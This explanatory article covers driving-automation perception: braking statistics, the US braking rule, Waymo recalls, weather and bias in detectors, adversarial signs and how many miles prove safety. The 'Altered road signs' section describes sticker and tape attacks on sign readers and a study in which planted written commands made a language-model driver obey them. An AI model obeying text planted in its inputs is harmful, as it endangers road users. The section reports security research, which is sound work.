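The gap between 49% for vehicles and 8.5% for pedestrians and cyclists is too wide for switched-off systems to explain. The back of a car is wide, returns a strong radar echo and has its own lights at night. PARTS's *Largest Government-Automaker Study* (2022) found that rear-end braking still performed well in poor light and bad weather. A pedestrian is narrow, returns a weak echo and may enter the car's path from the side at the last moment.

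Some of these crashes would happen even with perfect perception. Suppose a person steps off the kerb 1.5 metres from the path of a car that is 15 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. Walking at 1.4 metres per second, the person reaches that path in just over a second, about when the car would arrive. The car needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it just avoids the person if it brakes at the first step. If the software takes half a second to confirm that the person is crossing, the car hits them at about 32 km/h.

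IIHS found a larger benefit for pedestrians than PARTS did. In 2022 its researcher Jessica Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer such crashes and 30% fewer that caused injury. The difference may be partly because the PARTS figure covers a different mix of models and includes cyclists, whom many early systems were not built to detect. Neither study was an experiment, so the true effect could lie anywhere between them.

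Cicchino also split the crashes by lighting. Pedestrian braking cut the risk by about a third both in daylight and after dark on lit streets. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Those are serious gaps, because about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

### The American braking rule

In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, that would force carmakers to close some of these gaps. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its terms. Every new car and light truck must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. NHTSA estimated that the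 rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The deadline to comply was 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the standard a disastrous decision and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month so the new administration could review the rule.

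At the end of November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031. Despite the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency finishes the process. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the Transportation Department was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

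Morrison's reason is hard to reconcile with the steady progress in preventing rear-end crashes. It is easier to defend for pedestrians at night, the rule's hardest requirement for perception. It is unclear whether two more years will help, since carmakers improve fastest on what someone tests. In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder rear-end test, with speeds up to 43 mph and targets that included a dummy motorcycle and a trailer. Only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned the top rating. A year later, most of the 30 models IIHS had tested earned one of the top two ratings.

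### What driverless taxis handle

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, in cities that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. NHTSA wrote in October 2025 that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week. St-Pierre (2026) writes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the 2,895 cars in a recent federal inquiry are nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, which implies a total of about 4,000. Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service in Las Vegas, and companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai operate in several Chinese cities.

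With nobody at the wheel, these cars drive at night, give way to pedestrians away from crossings, pass double-parked vans and turn left across traffic. In November 2025 Waymo began taking passengers on freeways. According to the company's own comparison, its cars crash less often per mile than human drivers. So for everyday traffic in the cities where they operate, perception is good enough to work without human supervision.

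Waymo's recalls are the best public record of what still goes wrong. A US company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA and repair it. Since Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, it has usually finished the repair before it files the report. The table lists six recalls from its filings.

| Report dated | Situation | Cars | Repair completed |
|---|---|---|---|
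| February 2024 | A pickup on tow at an angle | 444 | 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | A utility pole in an alley | 672 | 6 June 2024 |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits from 20 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 |

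### A towed pickup, a pole and some chains

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind clipped the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and called the situation exceptionally rare. The cars had apparently detected the pickup but wrongly predicted its path, much as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg. Cars running identical software tend to repeat an error whenever they meet its cause, whereas two human drivers would have been unlikely to make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

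In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of crash could happen only if several conditions were met at once. The pole had to stand within the road, where Waymo's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score", and nothing else nearby could be making the car steer clear.

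A score like this presumably lets the car drive through objects like a plastic bag or overhanging weeds without braking. Here the software detected the pole but treated it as safe to hit. Waymo corrected the software and the map. The map normally keeps cars away from poles because a kerb usually separates the poles from the road, so this weakness in perception may have existed for a long time without causing a crash.

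The 2025 recall covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Chains are hard to detect because they are thin. At 30 metres, neighbouring lidar scan lines separated by a tenth of a degree are about five centimetres apart, so most of a nearly level chain can fall between them. In a camera image, the chain may be less than a pixel thick.

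Even so, the cars may have detected some of the chains they hit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions either to how its software detected the object or to how it responded, without giving the number of each, so it is unclear whether better sensing would have prevented them. Waymo wrote that its update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

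### School buses

In 2018, Sacha Arnoud used the example of a school bus to explain why a car needs to know what objects are as well as where they are. When a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers behind it and oncoming drivers on an undivided road must stop until it withdraws the signals, because children may be crossing.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known failure to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

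Waymo's cars had an older rule against blocking buses and emergency vehicles. The new predictions sometimes made the software conclude that a stopped school bus was trying to move and that the Waymo car was in its way, so the car drove on to clear the road. The car had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but the software misinterpreted the situation. The old rule was sensible and had been harmless until engineers changed a different part of the system, which is a reason to retest old behaviour after every update, even one that seems unrelated.

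NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

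Austin's school district had meanwhile counted 19 incidents. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was still crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so.

#### After the fix

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an Austin street with two lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what the bus's cameras recorded. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car but does not drive it. The assistant,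 in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind followed.

The software did most things right in this case. It stopped and asked for help instead of guessing, and the mistake was the human's. But its request for help suggests that it could not tell with confidence whether the school bus's lights and stop arms were active, even in daylight and clear weather. That is what a car most needs to know about a school bus. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, also passed the bus that morning, but drivers breaking the law are a poor standard for judging Waymo's car.

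Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. No sensor on the car could have detected a child through the SUV. But a cautious driver would expect children near a school in the morning, so the dispute is about whether 17 mph was too fast. NHTSA has opened a separate investigation.

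On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its school-bus investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after November 2025, when the repair was supposedly complete. NHTSA is using the query to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

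Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is some evidence of progress, since Austin's buses carry cameras and the district has been counting closely. But it doesn't show that no car has passed a bus since March, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and issue a ticket. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

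NHTSA's finding also needs careful reading, because the fault was widespread for only about two months before the repair and the period after it was much longer. If Waymo's cars had passed ten buses a month during those two months and three a month over the next eight months of school, there would have been 20 incidents before the repair and 24 after. Most would have come after the repair even though the rate had fallen by 70%. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Even a 70% cut would be a poor result for a recall, which is meant to remove the defect.

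The published counts also differ because they measure different things. The school districts recorded 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta, Waymo traced 12 citations to the August software, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin. The cause of the later incidents is not public. They could come from the original fault, wrong answers by remote assistants, a failure to recognise the signals, or something else.

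### Floodwater and roadworks

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Of the six recalls, this is the clearest case in which perception gave a usable warning but the car responded wrongly. As an immediate remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was a risk. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report.

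The construction recall involved two sets of events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and began to return them on 25 June.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is fairly clear that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, but it doesn't establish whether the cameras missed them or the software misinterpreted them. Waymo gave two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents, one or both of which may have applied. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have recognised it but given more weight to avoiding another hazard. The remedy addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction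 zone.

Cones are difficult because their importance has little to do with their size. A detector can correctly find two cones three metres apart without the system recognising that together they close a lane. An occupancy grid would mark the gap as free space because a car can fit through it. Waymo hopes its language-trained networks will provide the reasoning needed to infer such closures.

### Darkness, rain and snow

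Real incidents show what goes wrong on the road, but they seldom show how often it happens. In a controlled test, an engineer can change one thing at a time and repeat the run.

Tests most consistently find weaknesses in the dark. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, tested four sedans from that model year and found their pedestrian braking ineffective at night. IIHS then introduced a night test on an unlit track. When it published the first results in 2022, four of 23 cars earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest mark or no credit. Some carmakers could therefore do well on the test with equipment already on sale.

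In early 2025 IIHS published a test of three popular SUVs in which a dummy crossed a dark road in different clothes. The Subaru, which used a pair of cameras, hit the dummy once. The Honda and the Mazda hit it in more than four out of five runs, and they generally did worse when it wore reflective strips like those road workers wear. The most likely explanation is that their systems were trained on few images of people in reflective clothing, so the bright bands broke up the outline they had learned.

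Rain has been studied less. In 2021 AAA sprayed water on the windscreens of four cars to simulate heavy rain. At 35 mph, the cars hit a stopped dummy car in a third of the runs. The lane-keeping systems let the car cross the line in 69% of runs. The water fell only in front of the camera, so the test could not show how well radar works in a real downpour. Crash data from PARTS are more reassuring about braking to prevent rear-end crashes in bad weather, perhaps because most rain is lighter than the rain AAA simulated. The federal inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and fog shows that poor visibility was still a problem in 2026.

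Research detectors can fail badly on degraded images. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested standard detectors on images with artificial fog, snow, frost, blur and noise. The detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their original scores. Training them on pictures repainted in random artistic styles recovered some of the loss, probably because it stopped them from relying on fine texture. These detectors had been trained mostly on clear images and had no data from other sensors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a Waymo robotaxi would perform.

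Falling snow also affects lidar, because flakes reflect some of the pulses and appear as points in empty air. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich added simulated snowflakes to scans made in clear weather and trained detectors on them. Accuracy on real scans from snowy roads rose by about two points at best. Waymo has tested its cars in snow for years, but the five cities listed earlier get little of it, so the safety record there provides almost no evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

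### Objects that detectors rarely meet

In 2022, Chinese researchers built a test set called CODA from 1,500 real street scenes chosen because they contained unusual things such as stray animals, odd vehicles or debris on the road. Detectors trained on large collections of ordinary driving had an average recall of at most 12.8%. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how closely a predicted box must overlap the object. This is a harsh measure, since a badly placed box counts as a miss even though it might still make a car brake. The figure also applies to detectors limited to a fixed list of categories, and newer designs add occupancy grids because of that limit.

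Ordinary cars have a milder form of the problem. IIHS reported in 2023 that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, with motorcycles by 41%, and with large trucks by 38%. Motorcycles and large trucks are less common than cars and look different from behind. Results from the institute's newer test suggest this gap is closing quickly, probably because carmakers now know that IIHS tests for it.

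Driverless taxis rarely seem to miss a large object altogether. A labelled training set could easily include objects like the towed pickup, the pole and the cones. But the pickup moved in an unusual way, the pole stood in an unusual place, and the cones had an unusual meaning as a group. Detection scores don't measure any of that, so a better score on CODA would probably not have prevented most of the recalls.

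### Children and people with darker skin

In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern of Georgia Tech labelled pedestrians in a large set of American street images by skin tone. Standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on people with darker skin. Time of day and partly hidden pedestrians did not explain the difference. The images contained far more people with lighter skin, and giving more weight to those with darker skin in training narrowed the gap.

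A larger study, led by researchers in London and Beijing, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four public collections of street images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first version of the paper, in 2023, also reported that they missed people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin. The later version emphasizes age, and the detection of women at night.

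The result for children is much stronger than the other one. The gap arises partly because a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and small figures are harder to detect. It is still dangerous, since a car should be most careful around children. AAA saw something similar in its 2019 test of cars on sale. When a child-sized dummy ran out from between two parked cars, the test cars hit it in 89% of runs at 20 mph. But that test measured reaction time as much as recognition, and an adult dummy running out would also have been hard to avoid.

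All this evidence on skin tone comes from research detectors that used single camera images. Radar and lidar depend very little on skin colour, and a car follows people over many frames. It is unknown whether the cars of 2026 detect people of some skin tones less well than others, because the usual track tests use standard dummies in standard clothes. Carmakers and Waymo could check their own recordings, and the results would be worth publishing even if they were reassuring.

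### Altered road signs

A network can misread a picture that looks almost normal to a person. In the best-known demonstration on a road sign, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign in 2018. They used the network's gradients to calculate where the stickers would increase its error. In video filmed from a moving car, the network read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in about 85% of the frames they tested.

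The attackers targeted a network that only classified signs already cropped from the image. They knew the network's weights, which someone attacking a commercial car normally would not. A driverless car that stores stop signs on its map also has a second source of information about them.

Altered or fake signs can also fool commercial cars. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up until the driver braked. A newer Mobileye camera read it correctly. The same year, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel inserted a stop sign into a video on a roadside screen for less than half a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped for it.

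In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published the most systematic test of known attacks on sign-reading systems, using several recent cars from different makers. One attack worked every time against a particular function of one system, but most worked far less well than on research networks. The main reason seems to be that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position.

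If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign from it becomes harder, but fooling it with a fake sign becomes easier. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the network in 90% of frames, and the car gets 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attack would fail in most approaches. A fake sign that fools the network in only 10% of frames would have about an 88% chance of fooling it at least once in 20. Real frames are not independent, which changes these percentages but not the direction of either effect.

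Networks built on language models face a new version of the problem because they can read text in a scene. In early 2026, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University published a test in which they placed signs with written commands, such as an instruction to proceed, in street scenes. A general-purpose model acting as the driver followed the commands in about four cases out of five. The test used a research driving system, and no company sells a car that lets such a model drive unchecked. The result is still relevant to designs such as EMMA and Alpamayo, in which the same network interprets the scene and plans the path. A human driver at a red light would ignore a stranger's handwritten sign saying "proceed", and engineers will have to show that these networks do the same.

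## How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe

Waymo's recalls show which situations its cars have handled badly, but not whether the cars are safer than human drivers. The most direct way to find out is to count crashes, which takes an enormous amount of driving because serious crashes are rare.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has crashes of a certain kind at a rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a small r is almost exactly

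chance of no crash = exp(−r × n).

If a car crashes at the human rate of r crashes per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is about exp(−rn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this chance falls to 5% after about 3 / r miles. If the car has driven that far without a crash, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below the human rate.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The US death rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths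 & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

Even cars safer than human drivers could easily have a death during the test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, cars twice as safe a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe a 74% chance. A death would make the test longer, but it would not prove that the cars are dangerous. The fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

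Engineers also have reasons to trust a car before it drives on public roads, such as track tests and reviews of its design. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. Suppose the engineers think it 80% likely that their car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 20% likely that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 97% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%. Strong safety claims therefore still depend heavily on evidence from before the launch.

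### Which claims are within reach

A record with no deaths can show only that a car is probably no worse than a human driver. Measuring the car's death rate takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Showing that a car is better than a human is harder still when the improvement is small. If the human rate is r₀ and the car's true rate is r₁, the distance is

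n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With these values, n is roughly 1.1 billion miles for a car that halves the human drivers' death rate, about 11 billion for one that cuts it by 20%, and 215 billion for one that cuts it by 5%.

It takes fewer miles to show that a car is safe when measuring more frequent events. The table gives three of Kalra and Paddock's human rates. It also includes serious-injury crashes, using their formulas and an assumed human rate of 0.21 per million miles.

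| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no events, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Serious-injury crashes | 0.21 | 14 million | 460 million | 590 million |
| Reported injuries | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.9 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

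Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026, can therefore make useful claims about serious injuries. If its cars had half as many serious-injury crashes per mile as human drivers, it would need about 59 million miles to show it. Showing the same reduction in deaths would take several times the miles Waymo has driven.

The engineer Peter Bishop thought crashes were the practical thing to count. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that driverless cars will keep the seat belts and air bags that stop a crash from becoming fatal. Counting crashes is reasonable if driverless cars crash in the same ways as people do. But a car that avoids nearly all minor bumps and occasionally fails to detect a lorry across a highway could have few crashes and many deaths. Serious-injury crashes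 are a better compromise, since they are closer to what matters and still frequent enough to count.

### Software updates

Test miles are evidence only about the version of the software that drove them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that testing must start again if even a single line of the planning code changes, because nobody can know whether the change has caused a new kind of failure.

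Counting miles from zero after each update is too strict for most updates, which leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. But an update can make a car less safe. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, made its cars pass stopped school buses. That version ran on most of the fleet for about two months. The fleet was then driving two million miles a week, so it would take seven weeks to drive the 14 million miles needed for the easiest claim about serious injuries. A single version might therefore barely reach that total. The 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths would take more than two and a half years.

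Companies can add up the miles driven by all their versions to get the average safety of everything they have released. This average is a fair guide to the next version if the company develops and tests it as carefully as the others and the cars stay in similar places. It is a much weaker guide to how the cars will perform in their first winter in a snowy city.

### Multiplying the failure rates of separate sensors

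Mobileye's researchers wanted cars that would cause a fatal accident at most once in a billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their rounded figure for human drivers. Showing that directly would take more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. Engineers can test perception on recordings, because a car's own decisions have little effect on what its sensors encounter, and can rerun each new version on the same data. But collecting a billion hours of recordings would still take 3.3 million ordinary cars a year, so the researchers proposed a way to check perception with far less driving.

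Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested building three perception systems that use different technologies, and treating a situation as dangerous only if at least two of them do. The car then misses a danger only if two systems miss it at once. If each system has a probability p of missing a danger in a given hour, and the same probability of raising a dangerous false alarm, then

chance of a combined failure ≤ 6 × c × p².

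The 6 comes from multiplying three possible pairs of systems by two kinds of mistake. The factor c is 1 if the systems fail independently, and larger if they tend to fail together. If c is 1, each system can fail about once in 77,000 hours and the combination will still meet the target. Engineers could then test each system separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings.

#### What a small correlation does

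Suppose two systems each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

chance that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p².

With a correlation of only 0.01, the first term is one in a million and the second is one in 100 million. The systems fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so c is about 100. When one system fails, the other also fails 1% of the time instead of 0.01%.

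A correlation that small can easily arise from bad weather. Suppose one hour in 100 is foggy, and each system fails in 1% of foggy hours and never otherwise. Each system then fails in one hour in 10,000. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail in one hour in a million, which is almost exactly the case above.

The Mobileye group included c in the formula to allow for some dependence, but argued that the dependence would be small because sensors fail in different ways. Radar works in bad weather, when cameras do poorly, but it can react to irrelevant metal objects that don't affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the group expected it to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that are not there. The argument is good for fog but weaker for a thin chain across a driveway, which both lidar and cameras can miss.

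#### Attempts to measure it

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, measured how often neural networks make the same mistakes. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or tiny photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both trained on the same pictures, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they trained on separate ones. Using different network designs made almost no difference.

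The group then imitated different sensors by giving each of five networks a different view of the same three-dimensional digit. The correlation fell to about 0.25. Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered it further, but the individual networks became less accurate.

These numbers are weak evidence about cars because the networks were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of the pictures, far more often than any usable driving system. Two views of a digit also have much more in common than a photograph and a radar echo. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledged that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

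Mathematically, engineers can get the full saving from separate testing only if they show that the correlation between the systems' failures is about as small as each system's failure rate. Showing that takes about as much data as testing the combined system. In the example above, either would take roughly 300 million hours. Engineers can shorten this by recording where they expect shared failures, such as in fog, but only for the shared causes they have thought of.

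#### Mobileye's position since 2017

Mobileye still develops separate sensing systems so that each can be tested with less data. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The company combines their systems in a finished vehicle. *True Redundancy* estimates that testing each system takes tens of thousands of hours of recordings, compared with hundreds of millions for every update if one network combines all the sensors. On its safety page, Mobileye calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two systems' chances, without the factor c that its researchers included in 2017.

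*The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, by a Mobileye author for the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison holds for software faults, but outside conditions can make both systems fail together, just as both phones lose their signal in a tunnel.

In later slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz extend the two-out-of-three vote to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A primary system proposes an answer and a guardian system checks it. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer from a third system, the fallback. The car goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail, so if each fails with probability p, the error is again of order p². They state openly that this assumes the failures are independent.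 They also argue that one network trained on all the sensors at once may learn to rely on radar and lidar, which are easier to learn from, and never make full use of the camera.

BMW uses a related design in Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers look away from the road in some conditions. The system calculates safety limits separately from each kind of sensor and switches to a safe fallback path if the car breaks two or more of those limits, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

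In 2024 Mobileye also raised its standard for a safe car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, wrote that crashing no more often than people is necessary but not enough, partly because human crash figures include drunk and distracted drivers. They wrote that a car must also avoid unreasonable risks, however rare. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* gives Shashua's example of a baby lying on the road.

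Separate systems are worth having, because even with a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, the two systems in the example fail together 100 times less often than either does alone. But tens of thousands of hours are enough to prove a very low failure rate only if the systems fail independently, and that independence is about as hard to prove as the failure rate itself.

### Why a test score is not a crash rate

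Engineers can't convert a detector's miss rate on a test set into crashes per million miles, because very few misses inevitably lead to a crash. Mobileye counts only failures that do as perception errors.

A detector's miss rate on single images does not show how safe the car is, partly because most misses are brief. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians in single images, and each car takes ten images a second. The first misses people at random in each image, so it misses the same person for a whole second only once in ten billion times. The second finds the same nine people out of ten in every image and never finds the tenth, perhaps because that person is in a wheelchair. A car using the second detector will sooner or later hit someone. Real detectors fall somewhere in between, and the single-image score does not show where.

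The distance at which a car detects a pedestrian also matters, though a test set may score near and far detections the same. At 50 km/h, a car that first detects a pedestrian 60 metres away has about four seconds to react, while one that first detects them at 10 metres cannot stop in time.

Errors in estimating another vehicle's position matter more in some directions than in others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is on the shoulder. A sideways error of five metres, about 3% of the distance, can make the car confuse the two cases, while the same error along the road would barely change how hard it has to brake.

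#### Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

Several researchers have therefore tried to score perception by how much its mistakes change what the car does. Mobileye's researchers proposed letting the planner choose an action based on the scene as perceived, then judging that action in the real scene. They would count perception as good enough if, in all but a small, fixed share of cases, the action is almost as good as the one the planner would have chosen with perfect information.

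*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) describes a score that runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planner gives probabilities for where the car will go next, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

score = the sum of p × ln(p / q),

where p is the probability of each position with the true objects and q is its probability with the detected ones.

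In a simplified case with two options, suppose the planner has a 90% probability of stopping when the detector reports a pedestrian ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian and that probability falls to 5%, the score is about 2.4, where zero is perfect. If the detector misses a parked car across the street and the probability falls from 90% to 89%, the score is about 0.0005. An ordinary miss rate would count the two misses equally.

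Paid online workers who compared detectors' outputs for the same scene agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones. This suggests that the score matches common sense, but not that cars with better-scoring detectors crash less.

A score that weighs perception errors by their effect on the car's planner is reliable only if the planner is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that engineers must check the planner first, and that scores from different planners are not comparable. Uber's software in the Tempe crash did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so for most of the time Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road, a score based on its planner would have treated failing to detect her as almost harmless.

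### What simulation can replace

A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Suppose that in road data a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 50,000 miles, and the simulated car hits the pedestrian in 0.2% of the variations engineers try. The estimated rate is then one such crash per 25 million miles. It would take about 75 million miles of driving on real roads to show that the rate is no higher.

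That estimate is reliable only if the frequency comes from real driving and the simulated pedestrian, van and sensors behave like real ones. Adding up such estimates also leaves out every situation that nobody thought to list, and few engineers would have listed a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the car safe. A simulator might correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the software. Engineers then change the planning software, and on very rare occasions the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers do not get confused, these crashes will not appear in the simulation.

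This objection is strong for how people react to a car, and much weaker for braking distances, which engineers can check on a track. Perception falls in between. Simulated images may lack the dirt, glare and odd objects of real ones. Gottschalk and colleagues hoped that neural networks could make simulated images more realistic, but noted that simulators would still contain too few kinds of objects and surroundings. Recordings from real sensors avoid much of this problem, but they cannot show what would have happened if the car had moved differently.

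Simulation is most useful for comparing two versions of the same software and for checking that an old fault has not come back. It can also help engineers decide whether a car is ready for a limited trial.

Companies have tried to learn more from road testing by counting disengagements, when a safety driver takes over. Disengagements are far more frequent than crashes, so the data builds up quickly. But a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that near misses predict the rare, difficult cases that cause accidents.

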